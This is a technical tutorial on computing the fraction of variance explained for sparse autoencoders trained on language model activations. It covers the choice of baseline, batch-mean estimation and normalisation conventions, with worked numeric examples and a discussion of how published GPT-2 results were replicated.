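# How to compute the fraction of variance explained by a sparse autoencoder

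## What the fraction of variance explained measures

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how closely a sparse autoencoder reproduces the internal activations of a neural network. Researchers train sparse autoencoders, mostly on language models, in the hope of splitting these activations into parts that a person can interpret. The autoencoder reproduces the activations by adding these parts together. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) names FVE as one of the two main measures researchers use to evaluate sparse autoencoders, along with how much the model's predictions worsen when a researcher removes a single part. Many papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 − FVE.

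The formula comes from regression, where it is called R². Regression usually predicts one number at a time, while a sparse autoencoder predicts a vector for each token. Extending the formula to vectors requires several choices, which people have made differently in their code.

### Activations, dictionaries and residuals

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token. An activation is the vector x for one token at one chosen place in the network. It has d coordinates, where d ranges from several hundred in small models to several thousand in larger ones. A single coordinate often responds to several unrelated concepts, so examining the coordinates one at a time is not very informative.

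A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, shallow network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Its first half, the encoder, computes a weight fᵢ for every direction dᵢ and sets nearly all of these weights to zero. Its second half, the decoder, adds up the weighted directions and a constant vector b, the bias:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

The result x̂ is the reconstruction. The set of directions is the dictionary, a word that people also use for the SAE as a whole. The dictionaries in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, have roughly 16,000 to one million directions. The residual, r = x − x̂, is the part of x that the reconstruction misses, and it also has d coordinates.

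L0 is the average number of directions with a nonzero weight on a token. Some code counts only weights above a small threshold, as in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Training has to keep both L0 and the residual small, but these aims conflict because an SAE with more active directions per token can generally reconstruct x more closely. An FVE is therefore hard to judge without knowing the SAE's L0. However, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, that an infinitely wide dictionary could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1 and still give no insight into the model. They treat the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as a necessary but not sufficient test of an SAE.

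### Why raw squared error is hard to read

SAE training usually minimises squared error, so the obvious score is the mean squared error (MSE) on text not used in training. This works well enough for comparing SAEs within one layer of one model, but it has two problems when comparing them across layers or models.

The squared error depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation and every reconstruction becomes ten times longer, the squared error becomes a hundred times larger, although the SAE captures as much as before. Lieberum and colleagues say that activation lengths can vary over multiple orders of magnitude between layers and sites in the network, so they rescaled the activations during training. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) also warn in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that MSE varies substantially across layers and model sizes, because activations in later layers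 tend to be longer.

The other reason is that papers take the mean over different things. All of them average over tokens, but some sum the squared errors over the d coordinates, while others average over the coordinates too. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) uses "MSE" for ‖x − x̂‖², the squared length of the residual, which is a sum over coordinates. Averaging over coordinates gives a number d times smaller. With 768 coordinates, an MSE of 76.8 under the first convention is 0.1 under the second, and readers may not be able to tell from a table of results which convention was used.

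Dividing the error by some measure of the activations' size removes both problems. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports explained variance, 0.9978 on its test images, as the main measure of reconstruction because the activations still had their original scale and the raw error depended on it. *FineScope* (2025) trains with an FVU-style ratio as the objective, so that errors are comparable across layers.

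### From regression to vectors

Suppose the data are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a model predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7. The errors are −1, 0, 0 and 1, and their squares sum to 2. To judge whether 2 is large, we compare the model with a baseline that always predicts the mean of the data, 5. The baseline's errors are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and their squares sum to 20. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the first sum divided by the second, 2/20 = 0.1, and R² is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

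Textbooks also describe R² as the squared correlation between predictions and data. The two definitions agree when the predictions come from an ordinary least-squares fit with an intercept, evaluated on the data used for the fit. Otherwise they can differ greatly. If the model had predicted 8, 6, 4 and 2 for the data 2, 4, 6 and 8, the squared correlation would be 1, but the squared errors would sum to 80 and R² would be 1 − 80/20 = −3. An SAE is not a least-squares regression fitted to the evaluation data, so the squared-error definition is the one to use for SAEs.

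Carrying it over to vectors takes one substitution. Where regression squares a number, take the squared length of a vector, ‖v‖², which is the sum of the squares of its coordinates. With μ for the mean activation of the evaluation set, and with both sums running over all its tokens, the score is

FVE = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²

This is the pooled centred FVE. "Pooled" means that the errors of all tokens and all coordinates are summed before any division, and "centred" means that the denominator measures distances from the mean. Dividing the denominator by the number of tokens gives the total variance of the activations, which is the sum of the variances of the d coordinates. Rescaling the activations and their reconstructions together does not change the FVE, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Replacing both sums with averages does not change it either,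 for the same reason. Rotating the coordinate axes also leaves it unchanged, because lengths do not depend on the axes.

Gao and colleagues divide their MSE by the error of always predicting the mean activation and call the result a normalised MSE. Lieberum and colleagues describe their FVU in nearly the same words.

An FVE of 1 means that every reconstruction is exact. An FVE of 0 means that the SAE's total squared error equals that of guessing the mean activation for every token. A negative FVE means that the SAE does worse than this constant guess, and there is no lower limit. A negative value on a trained SAE is often a sign of a set-up mistake, such as using activations from the wrong layer or scaling them differently than in training. An FVE of 0.9 means that the SAE's total squared error is a tenth of the constant guess's, not that 90% of the tokens or of the model's features were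 reconstructed correctly.

### A four-token example

This example uses four tokens with two coordinates each, so you can do the arithmetic by hand. Real evaluations use many thousands of tokens with hundreds of coordinates each. Let the activations be (4, 2), (16, −2), (9, −1) and (11, 1). Their mean μ is (10, 0). An SAE, which we call dictionary A, reconstructs them as follows.

| Token | Activation x | Reconstruction x̂ | Residual x − x̂ | ‖x − x̂‖² | x − μ | ‖x − μ‖² |
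| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (4, 2) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | (−6, 2) | 40 |
| 2 | (16, −2) | (15, −1) | (1, −1) | 2 | (6, −2) | 40 |
| 3 | (9, −1) | (8, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (−1, −1) | 2 |
| 4 | (11, 1) | (10, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Sum | | | | 6 | | 84 |

The pooled centred FVU is 6/84 = 0.071, and the FVE is 1 − 6/84 = 0.929. The raw MSE of the same dictionary is 6/4 = 1.5 if we sum over coordinates and 6/8 = 0.75 if we average over them. If all the activations and reconstructions were multiplied by ten, the sums of squares would be 600 and 8,400, and the FVE would still be 0.929.

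In the table, tokens 1 and 2 lie far from the mean and contribute 80 of the 84 units in the lower sum, while tokens 3 and 4 contribute 2 each. Every residual has a first coordinate of 1, so dictionary A's error has a constant part as well as a part that varies across tokens.

The example also shows why "explained" is a loose word here. In least-squares regression, the total is the sum of an explained part and a residual part, but this doesn't hold for dictionary A. The squared distances of its reconstructions from μ are 50, 26, 5 and 1, which add up to 82. Adding the residual sum of 6 gives 88, more than the total of 84. The only safe way to compute the score is therefore from the residuals.

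### What a high score can hide

The pooled sum weights each direction in activation space by how much the activations vary along it. In many language models, these weights are extremely uneven. A few coordinates take enormous values, which Delisle and Tan call "massive activations," at a few token positions. In the middle layers of the models they examined, the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

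They split the score to see the consequence. If w is the share of the variance along that direction, then

FVU = w × (FVU along the direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU of everything else)

Their SAEs reconstructed the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first term was nearly zero and the reported FVU was about (1 − w) times the FVU of everything else. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, which is about 890 times the reported FVU. The 99.96% figure is correct for total squared error, but that may not be what a reader wants to know.

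The score also doesn't measure how reconstruction errors affect the rest of the network. For that reason, Lieberum and colleagues use FVU only as a secondary measure of reconstruction. Their primary measure is the increase in the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

### The choices behind the number

The pooled centred formula is one way to fill in a more general recipe, squared error divided by the squared error of a baseline. Anyone who writes code for the recipe has to settle five things:

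- Which baseline prediction goes below the line. It can be the mean activation or the zero vector; *The Geometric Wall* (2026) uses zero, and so divides by ‖x‖².
- Which data supply the mean. The formula above takes it from the evaluation set, Delisle and Tan take it from the training activations, and *FineScope* computes a new one for every batch.
- How to combine tokens. One can sum the errors over all tokens and divide once, or form a ratio for each token and average the ratios.
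- How to combine dimensions. One can sum over the coordinates before dividing, or score each coordinate separately and give all the scores equal weight.
- Whether to centre the residual, which means subtracting its own mean before squaring. The variance of x − x̂ in the formula of Gupte and colleagues does this, and a constant error then costs the SAE nothing.

Authors who make different choices on these points may all call the result "explained variance". For dictionary A, the pooled centred value is 0.929, while other conventions in use give values from 0.725 to 0.988 for the same four tokens and residuals.

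## Choosing the baseline: zero or the mean activation

The first step in computing the score is to choose whether the baseline predicts the mean activation μ or the zero vector. With the mean, the denominator is Σ‖x − μ‖² and the score is the pooled centred FVE. With the zero vector, the denominator is Σ‖x‖² and the score is the uncentred FVE. In code, the two differ by a single subtraction, which is easy to forget. Its exact effect on the score can be derived with a little algebra.

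### The centring identity

Write each activation as its deviation from the mean plus the mean, x = (x − μ) + μ, and expand the squared length:

‖x‖² = ‖x − μ‖² + 2(x − μ)·μ + ‖μ‖²

Now add this up over the N tokens of the evaluation set. The deviations from the mean sum to the zero vector, so the middle terms cancel:

Σ‖x‖² = Σ‖x − μ‖² + N‖μ‖²

The total squared length of the activations therefore consists of their variation around the mean and a part that comes from the mean itself. The mean share m is the second part as a fraction of the total:

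m = N‖μ‖² / Σ‖x‖²

It is 0 when the activations average to zero and approaches 1 when they are all nearly the same vector. The variation makes up the remaining 1 − m, so Σ‖x − μ‖² = (1 − m) Σ‖x‖². Both scores have the same numerator, Σ‖x − x̂‖², and it follows that

uncentred FVU = (1 − m) × centred FVU

In the four-token example, the squared lengths of the activations are 20, 260, 82 and 122, which add up to 484. The mean is (10, 0), with a squared length of 100, so it contributes 4 × 100 = 400 of that total, and variation around the mean contributes the other 84. The mean share is 400/484 = 0.826. Dictionary A has a total squared error of 6, so its uncentred FVU is 6/484 = 0.012 and its uncentred FVE is 0.988, compared with a centred FVE of 0.929.

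In terms of the FVE, the relation is

uncentred FVE = m + (1 − m) × centred FVE

| Centred FVE | Uncentred FVE, m = 0.1 | Uncentred FVE, m = 0.5 | Uncentred FVE, m = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

An SAE can output μ for every token using only its bias, which gives it a centred FVE of 0 and an uncentred FVE of m. With m = 0.9, this useless SAE has an uncentred FVE of 0.90, and a mediocre SAE with a centred FVE of 0.70 has an uncentred FVE of 0.97. An SAE with twice the squared error of always outputting μ still has an uncentred FVE of 0.80, so the uncentred FVE can stay positive when a set-up mistake would make the centred FVE negative.

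The gap between the two scores is m × centred FVU, so it can't exceed the centred FVU. If an SAE leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, the choice of baseline changes its FVE by less than one percentage point. But switching from the mean baseline to zero still multiplies the FVU by 1 − m. With m = 0.9, the FVU falls from 0.01 to 0.001, which matters if someone compares FVUs as ratios or plots them on a logarithmic axis.

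The baseline doesn't affect the ranking of SAEs evaluated on the same activations, because m is the same for all of them, but it can affect a ranking across layers or models. For example, an SAE with a centred FVE of 0.70 on a layer with m = 0.9 has an uncentred FVE of 0.97, while an SAE with a centred FVE of 0.95 on a layer with m = 0.1 has an uncentred FVE of 0.955. Switching to the uncentred score reverses their ranking.

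### The case for each baseline

The algebra above works for any constant prediction c, not just zero:

Σ‖x − c‖² = Σ‖x − μ‖² + N‖μ − c‖²

The last term is zero only when c = μ, so the mean is the best constant guess and gives the lowest FVE of any constant baseline. This is a good reason to use it, because an SAE's bias b supplies a constant on every token without adding to L0. Gao and colleagues initialise the bias at the geometric median of a sample of activations, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. If that point is close to the mean, the bias alone would give an uncentred FVE close to m before any training.

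"Variance" means squared distance from the mean, but the uncentred score measures the fraction of squared length that the SAE accounts for. That is a reasonable quantity, but labelling it "variance explained" will mislead readers who know R² from regression.

The zero baseline is practical because it needs no estimate of the mean. It works on a single token, and the denominator for that token doesn't depend on the other text in the evaluation set. It also suits an SAE without a bias, which outputs zero when no direction is active and has to use its directions to reconstruct the mean activation as well as deviations from it.

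Another argument for comparing errors with ‖x‖ is that, in many language models, the next component first applies layer normalisation. This subtracts the average of a token's coordinates and rescales the vector to a standard length, so an error of a given size matters less on a long activation than on a short one. I find this persuasive as an argument for measuring relative error, but less so for the pooled uncentred FVE, which adds up the errors before dividing and so doesn't compare each error with the length of its own token's activation.

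The zero-baseline and mean-baseline scores both penalize an SAE for failing to reproduce the mean, because both have the whole residual in the numerator. If the SAE gets the mean wrong, its squared error rises by the same amount under either baseline.

A zero baseline causes similar trouble when researchers score an SAE by its effect on the language model's predictions. A common score sets the loss with the activations replaced by zeros to 0% and the loss of the intact model to 100%. Zeroing the activations damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million directions, scores 98.2% on this scale when they insert it into GPT-4, but they estimate that the resulting loss matches that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

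On balance, the mean is the better default for scores that people will compare. Anyone who has a reason to use zero can also report m, the squared norm of the mean activation divided by the mean squared norm of the activations, so that readers can recover the centred FVU by dividing the uncentred FVU by 1 − m.

Some training choices make the two baselines nearly agree. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* subtracts the mean of the training activations before training, so that the SAE learns variation around the average rather than an offset common to all images. The mean share of the resulting data is close to zero, so the centred and uncentred scores are nearly equal.

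Centring does not solve the problem of massive activations. Suppose a coordinate takes a huge value A on a fraction p of the tokens and is zero on the rest. Its mean square is pA² and the square of its mean is p²A², so centring removes a fraction p of its contribution to the denominator. That fraction is less than 1% if the large value occurs only on the first token of each 128-token text, and 100% if it occurs on every token.

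Leaving out the affected tokens sometimes works better than using a mean baseline. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component of Llama-3.1-8B's activations accounts for 97% of the variance when the first position is included, but only 3% when it is excluded. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component still accounts for 99.7% after the same exclusion. The misleading 99.96% score for that model was already computed with a mean baseline.

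### Marks and Bloom on the GPT-2 small dictionaries

A public exchange from 2024 shows how failing to subtract the mean can affect the variance explained, and how easy it is to overestimate that effect. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024), Joseph Bloom released twelve SAEs for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They were trained on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Each SAE has about 25,000 directions, and Bloom trained it on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. His post listed the variance explained at every layer, from 99.15% at layer 0 down to 91.12% at layer 10.

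Sam Marks, who had released his own SAEs and evaluation code, tried to replicate the results for layers 1 and 7. His L0 values roughly matched Bloom's, but his variance explained was lower and his losses were much higher. Bloom suggested that the choice of text might explain the differences, so Marks repeated the test on OpenWebText. The losses in the table are the model's cross-entropy loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. This measures how poorly the model predicts the next token, and is about 3.3 for the unmodified model.

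| Evaluation | Layer 1: variance explained | Layer 1: loss | Layer 7: variance explained | Layer 7: loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bloom's post | 98.37% | 3.33 | 93.08% | 3.45 |
| Marks, first run | 92% | 5.95 | 82% | 4.29 |
| Marks, OpenWebText | 95% | 6.45 | 86% | 4.38 |

Marks looked through Bloom's code and noticed that it squared the activations without first subtracting their mean. He thought this was probably why Bloom's variance explained was higher, and considered the difference fairly harmless. Bloom agreed that the subtraction was missing. In his training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, Bloom wrote that he normalised the MSE by the overall variance, which is how one would describe the centred score, so readers could not have learned about the missing subtraction from his description.

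Bloom then recomputed the variance explained with centring and got values very similar to his original ones, so the missing mean was a real mistake but apparently had little effect on these SAEs. If the baseline had caused the whole gap between Bloom's post and Marks's OpenWebText run, centring would have lowered Bloom's values to about 95% at layer 1 and 86% at layer 7. By the identity, the mean share would then have been 1 − 1.63/5 = 0.67 at layer 1 and 1 − 6.92/14 = 0.51 at layer 7. For pooled sums, a drop of one percentage point at layer 7 would correspond to a mean share of only about 0.13. Bloom did not post the new values. The identity may also hold only approximately, because the line of code that Marks pointed to sums over the coordinates of each token, and the code may then have taken a ratio per token.

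Another researcher, Logan Riggs, found that the large disagreement over the loss had a different cause. Bloom had evaluated the SAEs on texts of 128 tokens, the same length as in training, while Marks had used texts of any length. The reconstructions became much worse beyond 128 tokens. When Marks restricted his evaluation to 128 tokens, he replicated Bloom's results.

Marks did not see the same deterioration with an SAE he had trained on Pythia-70m, another small language model, and he guessed at two reasons. First, GPT-2 small adds a separately learned vector for each position in the text, so later positions may produce activations unlike any in the SAE's training data, whereas Pythia encodes position differently. Second, he had trained his own SAEs on texts of varying lengths up to 128 tokens. Because both factors changed at once, we can't tell from this comparison which one mattered.

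Context length probably affected the variance explained too, since longer texts change the activations in both the numerator and the denominator. Gao and colleagues found that activations at later positions are harder to reconstruct, even within 64-token texts. Marks and Bloom did not post centred scores for both short and long texts, so we don't know how much of the gap context length explains. Marks suggested reporting the loss both at the training length and at arbitrary lengths, and it would be sensible to report the FVE the same way.

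### Normalised MSE on rescaled activations

Gao and colleagues' normalised MSE uses the mean activation as its baseline, so it is a centred FVU. However, they change the activations in two steps before computing it.

First, they subtract from each token's activation vector the average of its own d coordinates. This is easy to confuse with subtracting the mean activation μ, since both are called "subtracting the mean". The token's average is a single number that is subtracted from all of that token's coordinates, and it varies from token to token. The mean activation μ is a vector with a separate value for each coordinate, and it is the same for all tokens.

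In the four-token example, the first activation is (4, 2). Subtracting the average of its coordinates, 3, gives (1, −1). The other three activations become (9, −9), (5, −5) and (5, −5). Each token's coordinates now sum to zero, but the mean of the four tokens is (5, −5), and the mean share is 200/264 = 0.76. Subtracting token averages leaves most of the mean in place, so the choice between a zero baseline and a mean baseline matters as much as before.

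Second, they divide each vector by its length, so that every token has length 1. If y is the result for one token, ŷ its reconstruction and ȳ the mean of y over the tokens, the normalised MSE is

Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

Since every ‖y‖² is 1, the total squared length is N, the mean's share of it is ‖ȳ‖², and the centring identity gives a denominator of N(1 − ‖ȳ‖²).

Rescaling activations to unit length changes how much each token counts. If one activation is ten times as long as another and the SAE makes the same relative error on both, the longer one contributes a hundred times as much squared error to the ordinary pooled sum. After rescaling, they contribute equally. Gao and colleagues think one of the main effects is to give less weight to the first token of each text, because its activation is more than ten times as long as the others in most layers of GPT-2 small. For example, if the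 first activation in a 64-token text is ten times as long as each of the others, it has 100/163 = 61% of the total squared length before rescaling and 1/64 = 1.6% after.

First tokens are also unusually easy to reconstruct, so giving them a large weight would overstate how well an SAE reconstructs the other tokens. But errors on first tokens still matter. Gao and colleagues found that replacing the activation with its reconstruction hurts predictions more at the first position, even though the normalised MSE is lower there. They suggest that the large activation mainly serves the attention layers at later tokens.

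Length also affects the score beyond first tokens. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes the lengths of residual-stream activations as heavy-tailed, and compares standard SAEs with ones that match activations to directions by angle alone. Some directions in the standard SAE have no close counterpart in the angle-based one, and these fire 22 times more often on the longest quarter of activations than on the shortest. For the angle-based SAE's unmatched directions, the figure is 4.7 times. A score that weights tokens by squared length will give such directions more credit than a score computed on unit-length data.

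We can see the effect on a score by rescaling the four tokens and dictionary A's reconstructions. We have to skip subtracting the token averages, because with only two coordinates this would make all four unit-length vectors identical. (With hundreds of coordinates it removes just one dimension.) Dividing the squared errors 2, 2, 1 and 1 by the squared lengths gives 0.100, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.008, which average 0.032. The mean of the four unit-length activations has a squared length of 0.945, so the baseline error is 1 − 0.945 = 0.055 per token. The FVU is 0.032/0.055 = 0.58, and the FVE is only 0.42.

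The centred FVE of the original activations was 0.929. Both figures are correct, but they describe different data. The second token was far from the mean mainly because it was long, and reproducing that length raised dictionary A's FVE. After rescaling, only differences in direction remain, and the dictionary captures those badly. The first token, which is the shortest, now accounts for 78% of the squared error. An SAE trained on unit-length activations would presumably have done better, since it would have learned to reduce these errors. Converting a normalised MSE on unit-length data into the FVU of the original activations also requires the length and error of each token.

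### The formula in OpenAI's example code

Gao and colleagues released their GPT-2 small SAEs in a code repository, OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* (2024). Its front page has a short example that runs a one-sentence prompt through the model, reconstructs the activations at layer 6 and prints a variable named `normalized_mse`. For each token, the code computes

‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

Unlike the normalised MSE in the paper, this calculation uses zero as the baseline instead of the mean activation, and it gives a separate ratio for each token instead of one for the whole set. A mean baseline would be impractical in this example because a prompt of a few words is too short to give a useful estimate of the mean.

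The two quantities are still closely related. Dividing a token's squared error by its squared length gives the squared error after rescaling to unit length, so the average of the example's ratios is an uncentred FVU of unit-length activations. For dictionary A, this is 0.032, which is the centred value of 0.58 multiplied by 1 − 0.945, consistent with the identity.

For real activations, another difference is that the example code divides by the squared length of the original activation without first subtracting the token's average. If that average is a, skipping the subtraction makes the squared length larger by d × a², and the ratio smaller still. Someone who runs the example on a new SAE and compares the output with the paper's curves could therefore conclude that the SAE is far better than it is.

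### Reading the constant in the scaling fit

The paper's best-known use of normalised MSE is a scaling law, a formula for how the error falls as training compute grows. For SAEs trained on GPT-4 activations, Gao and colleagues fitted

L = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where L is the normalised MSE and C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. With C = 0.00001, the formula gives L = 0.24, or an FVE of 0.76. As C grows without limit, the second term vanishes and L approaches 0.09.

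Because L is a centred FVU, the constant means that 9% of the variance of the unit-length activations around their mean would remain unexplained, and the FVE would level off at 0.91. SAEs need not miss 9% of the variance of GPT-4's original activations, or 9% of their squared length. For example, if the unit-length activations had a mean share of 0.5, the same reconstructions would have an uncentred FVU of 0.045.

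The limit is also a long extrapolation. The formula still gives 0.146 at C = 1, which is as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining, and the SAEs in the fit used a tiny fraction of that compute. The constant also depends on how many directions may be active. For SAEs trained until they stopped improving, Gao and colleagues separately fitted the error as a function of the number of directions, n, and the number active on each token, k. As n grows, the error approaches exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k), which is about 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.16 for k = 512. They expect this fit to hold only while k is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d.

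Gao and colleagues kept the constant because their fit was substantially worse without it. They had initially expected the error to fall towards zero, since an arbitrarily large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly. They tentatively suggest that activations contain some unstructured noise, which an SAE learns extremely slowly. When they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random noise, the error fell with an exponent of only −0.04 in the number of directions, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of similar dimension. Over the range of sizes they could test, such a slow decline would look much like a constant. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* starts from this unexplained remainder.

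## Estimating the mean from batches or from the whole dataset

The mean activation μ in the denominator is an average over the whole evaluation set, which often doesn't fit in memory. One million activations with 4,096 coordinates take up about 16 GB at four bytes per number, so evaluation code usually reads them in batches and discards each batch after scoring it. This means μ isn't available yet when the code scores the first batch. A common shortcut is to subtract each batch's own mean, compute a score per batch, and average the scores.

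Computing the fraction on each batch and averaging the results changes the answer in two ways. Measuring distances from each batch's mean instead of the dataset's mean makes the denominator smaller, and averaging the ratios weights the batches differently than dividing the summed numerators by the summed denominators would.

### Variance between batches

Suppose batch j has nⱼ tokens with mean μⱼ. By the centring identity, applied within this batch, the squared distances of its tokens from μ exceed their squared distances from μⱼ by nⱼ‖μⱼ − μ‖² in total. Adding up all the batches gives

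Σ‖x − μ‖² = Σ‖x − μⱼ‖² + Σ nⱼ‖μⱼ − μ‖²

where the first two sums run over all tokens, with μⱼ the mean of the token's own batch, and the last sum runs over batches. This is the law of total variance: the total is the variation within batches plus the variation between batch means. Code that subtracts batch means leaves the last term out of the denominator. If s is that term's share of the total, and the code still sums over all batches before dividing, then

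batch-centred FVU = centred FVU / (1 − s)

The numerator is the same as before, so the FVU rises and the FVE falls.

If tokens 1 and 3 of the four-token example form one batch and tokens 2 and 4 form the other, the batch means are (6.5, 0.5) and (13.5, −0.5). Every token has a squared distance of 8.5 from its batch mean, so the variation within batches is 34. The other 50 of the total 84 comes from the batch means, each of which has a squared distance of 12.5 from μ, counted once for each of the four tokens. Dictionary A's squared error is still 6, so its FVE falls from 0.929 to 1 − 6/34 = 0.824. Both batches have an error of 3 and a denominator of 17, so averaging the per-batch FVEs does not contribute to the drop.

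An SAE has a batch-centred FVE of 0 if it does as well as guessing each batch's own mean. That baseline is harder to beat than μ because it uses information about which batch a token is in. Always guessing μ gives a centred FVE of 0 but a batch-centred FVE of −s/(1 − s), which is −1.47 for these two batches.

An R² function from the Kempner Institute can give either score, depending on how someone calls it. Its documentation describes a score of 0 as a reconstruction "as good as the mean". The function takes only a batch of activations and their reconstructions, so the mean has to come from that batch. Passing in the whole evaluation set at once would give a score relative to μ, while calling the function on each batch separately would give scores relative to the batch means.

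### Shuffled tokens and whole documents

If a batch consists of B tokens drawn independently, the expected squared distance between its mean and μ is σ²/B, where σ² is the total variance of the activations. The expected value of s is therefore 1/B, and the denominator is multiplied by (B − 1)/B on average. With B = 4,096, this reduces the denominator by about 0.02%, which is negligible. With B = 8, the reduction is 12.5%, and with B = 1 the denominator is zero, because a single token is its own mean.

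*FineScope* uses batch means in its training loss and reports a batch size of 8. If a batch is eight independent activations, the FVU term is about 8/7 of what it would be with a fixed mean. In a loss, this mostly changes the balance between reconstruction and the sparsity penalty. If a batch is eight texts of several hundred tokens each, it contains many more activations, but they are not independent.

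Tokens from the same document tend to have similar activations because they share a language, a subject and a style. Let ρ be the average of (x − μ)·(x′ − μ) over pairs of different tokens from the same document, divided by σ². For a batch of D independently chosen documents with T tokens each, the expected share between batches is

s = (1 + (T − 1)ρ) / (DT)

This follows from expanding the squared distance between the batch mean and μ into inner products over all pairs of tokens. On average, a token paired with itself contributes σ², two different tokens from the same document contribute ρσ², and two tokens from different documents contribute zero. When T is large, s is roughly ρ/D, so it depends on the number of documents rather than the number of tokens.

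The table uses ρ = 0.2, which is an illustrative value, and an SAE with a centred FVE of 0.900.

| Contents of each batch | Variance between batches | Batch-centred FVE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 independent tokens | 12.5% | 0.886 |
| 4,096 independent tokens | 0.02% | 0.900 |
| 32 documents of 128 tokens | 0.6% | 0.899 |
| 8 documents of 512 tokens | 2.5% | 0.897 |
| 1 document of 4,096 tokens | 20% | 0.875 |

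The last four rows have the same batch size, but s is about 800 times larger for a single document than for independent tokens. If all the documents in a batch are on one topic, s stays large however many there are. This happens when an evaluation file has all its computer code before all its news articles and is read in order, because the batch means then differ by topic.

Shuffling tokens across many documents removes most of this. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) divides an auxiliary training loss by squared distances from the batch mean, but it draws its batches of 4,096 from shuffled chunks of one million activations. Each chunk covers roughly 490 stretches of text. If each stretch were a single document with ρ = 0.2, s would still be below 0.1%.

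There seems to be no published test of how the FVE changes with batch size or shuffling. In Li's results, eight SAEs for layer 3 of Pythia-70m had FVUs between 0.1090 and 0.1094 on 512 activations, and between 0.1128 and 0.1131 on 1,048,576 others. The FVU was about 3% lower on the small sample. Estimating the mean from only 512 activations doesn't explain this, because it would shrink the denominator by about 0.2% and so raise the FVU slightly. The difference more likely comes from the choice of tokens. Within each sample, all eight SAEs were scored on the same tokens, so the narrow range across SAEs doesn't show how much the score would change on another sample.

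A direct test would take little compute, because s depends only on the activations. Anyone can measure s without an SAE by computing the variation within batches at several batch sizes, before and after shuffling.

### Averaging the scores of batches

The second effect occurs even when every batch has the correct mean. Suppose tokens 1 and 2 are in one batch and tokens 3 and 4 are in the other. Both batch means are now (10, 0), so s is zero and no variance is missing. The FVUs of the two batches are 4/80 = 0.05 and 2/4 = 0.5, and their average is 0.275, which gives an FVE of 0.725. Dividing the total error by the total variation still gives an FVU of 6/84 and an FVE of 0.929.

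The ratio of totals is also an average of the batch FVUs, but it weights each batch by its denominator. The first batch has 80/84 of the weight, while in the simple average it has half. If Vⱼ is the denominator of batch j and FVUⱼ its score, then for equally weighted batches

average of FVUⱼ = ratio of totals − cov(Vⱼ, FVUⱼ) / average of Vⱼ

The average of the per-batch FVEs equals the FVE computed from the summed numerators and denominators if all batches have the same denominator, or if a batch's FVU is uncorrelated with its denominator. When the squared error is about the same in every batch, batches with little variation have high FVUs, so the covariance is negative and averaging gives a lower FVE than summing first.

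Averaging can also raise the FVE and change which SAE looks better. A second dictionary might have a squared error of 12 on tokens 1 and 2 and 0.4 on tokens 3 and 4. Its total error is about twice dictionary A's, and its pooled FVE is 1 − 12.4/84 = 0.852. But its batch FVUs are 0.15 and 0.1, so its averaged FVE is 0.875, well above dictionary A's 0.725. If the code sums before dividing and scores all the SAEs on the same batches, subtracting batch means can't reverse a ranking, because the SAEs share one denominator.

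Massive activations can make the denominators extremely uneven across batches, especially when they occur mainly at the first position of each text, as Delisle and Tan found in Llama-3.1-8B. In an invented example with similar proportions, suppose the first token of every 128-token text has a squared distance of 4,000 from μ and a squared error of 4, while every other token has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.2. Pooling all the tokens gives an FVU of 29.4/4,127 = 0.007. If each batch is half a text, the first half has an FVU of 0.004 and the second half has 0.2. Their average is 0.102, about fourteen times the pooled value, even though both calculations use the same μ.

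With shuffled batches of 4,096 tokens, each batch would contain about 32 first tokens, and the average would exceed the pooled FVU by less than 3%. Large shuffled batches reduce both effects. The remaining difference is roughly proportional to 1/B, and it is larger at any given B when a few tokens carry most of the variance.

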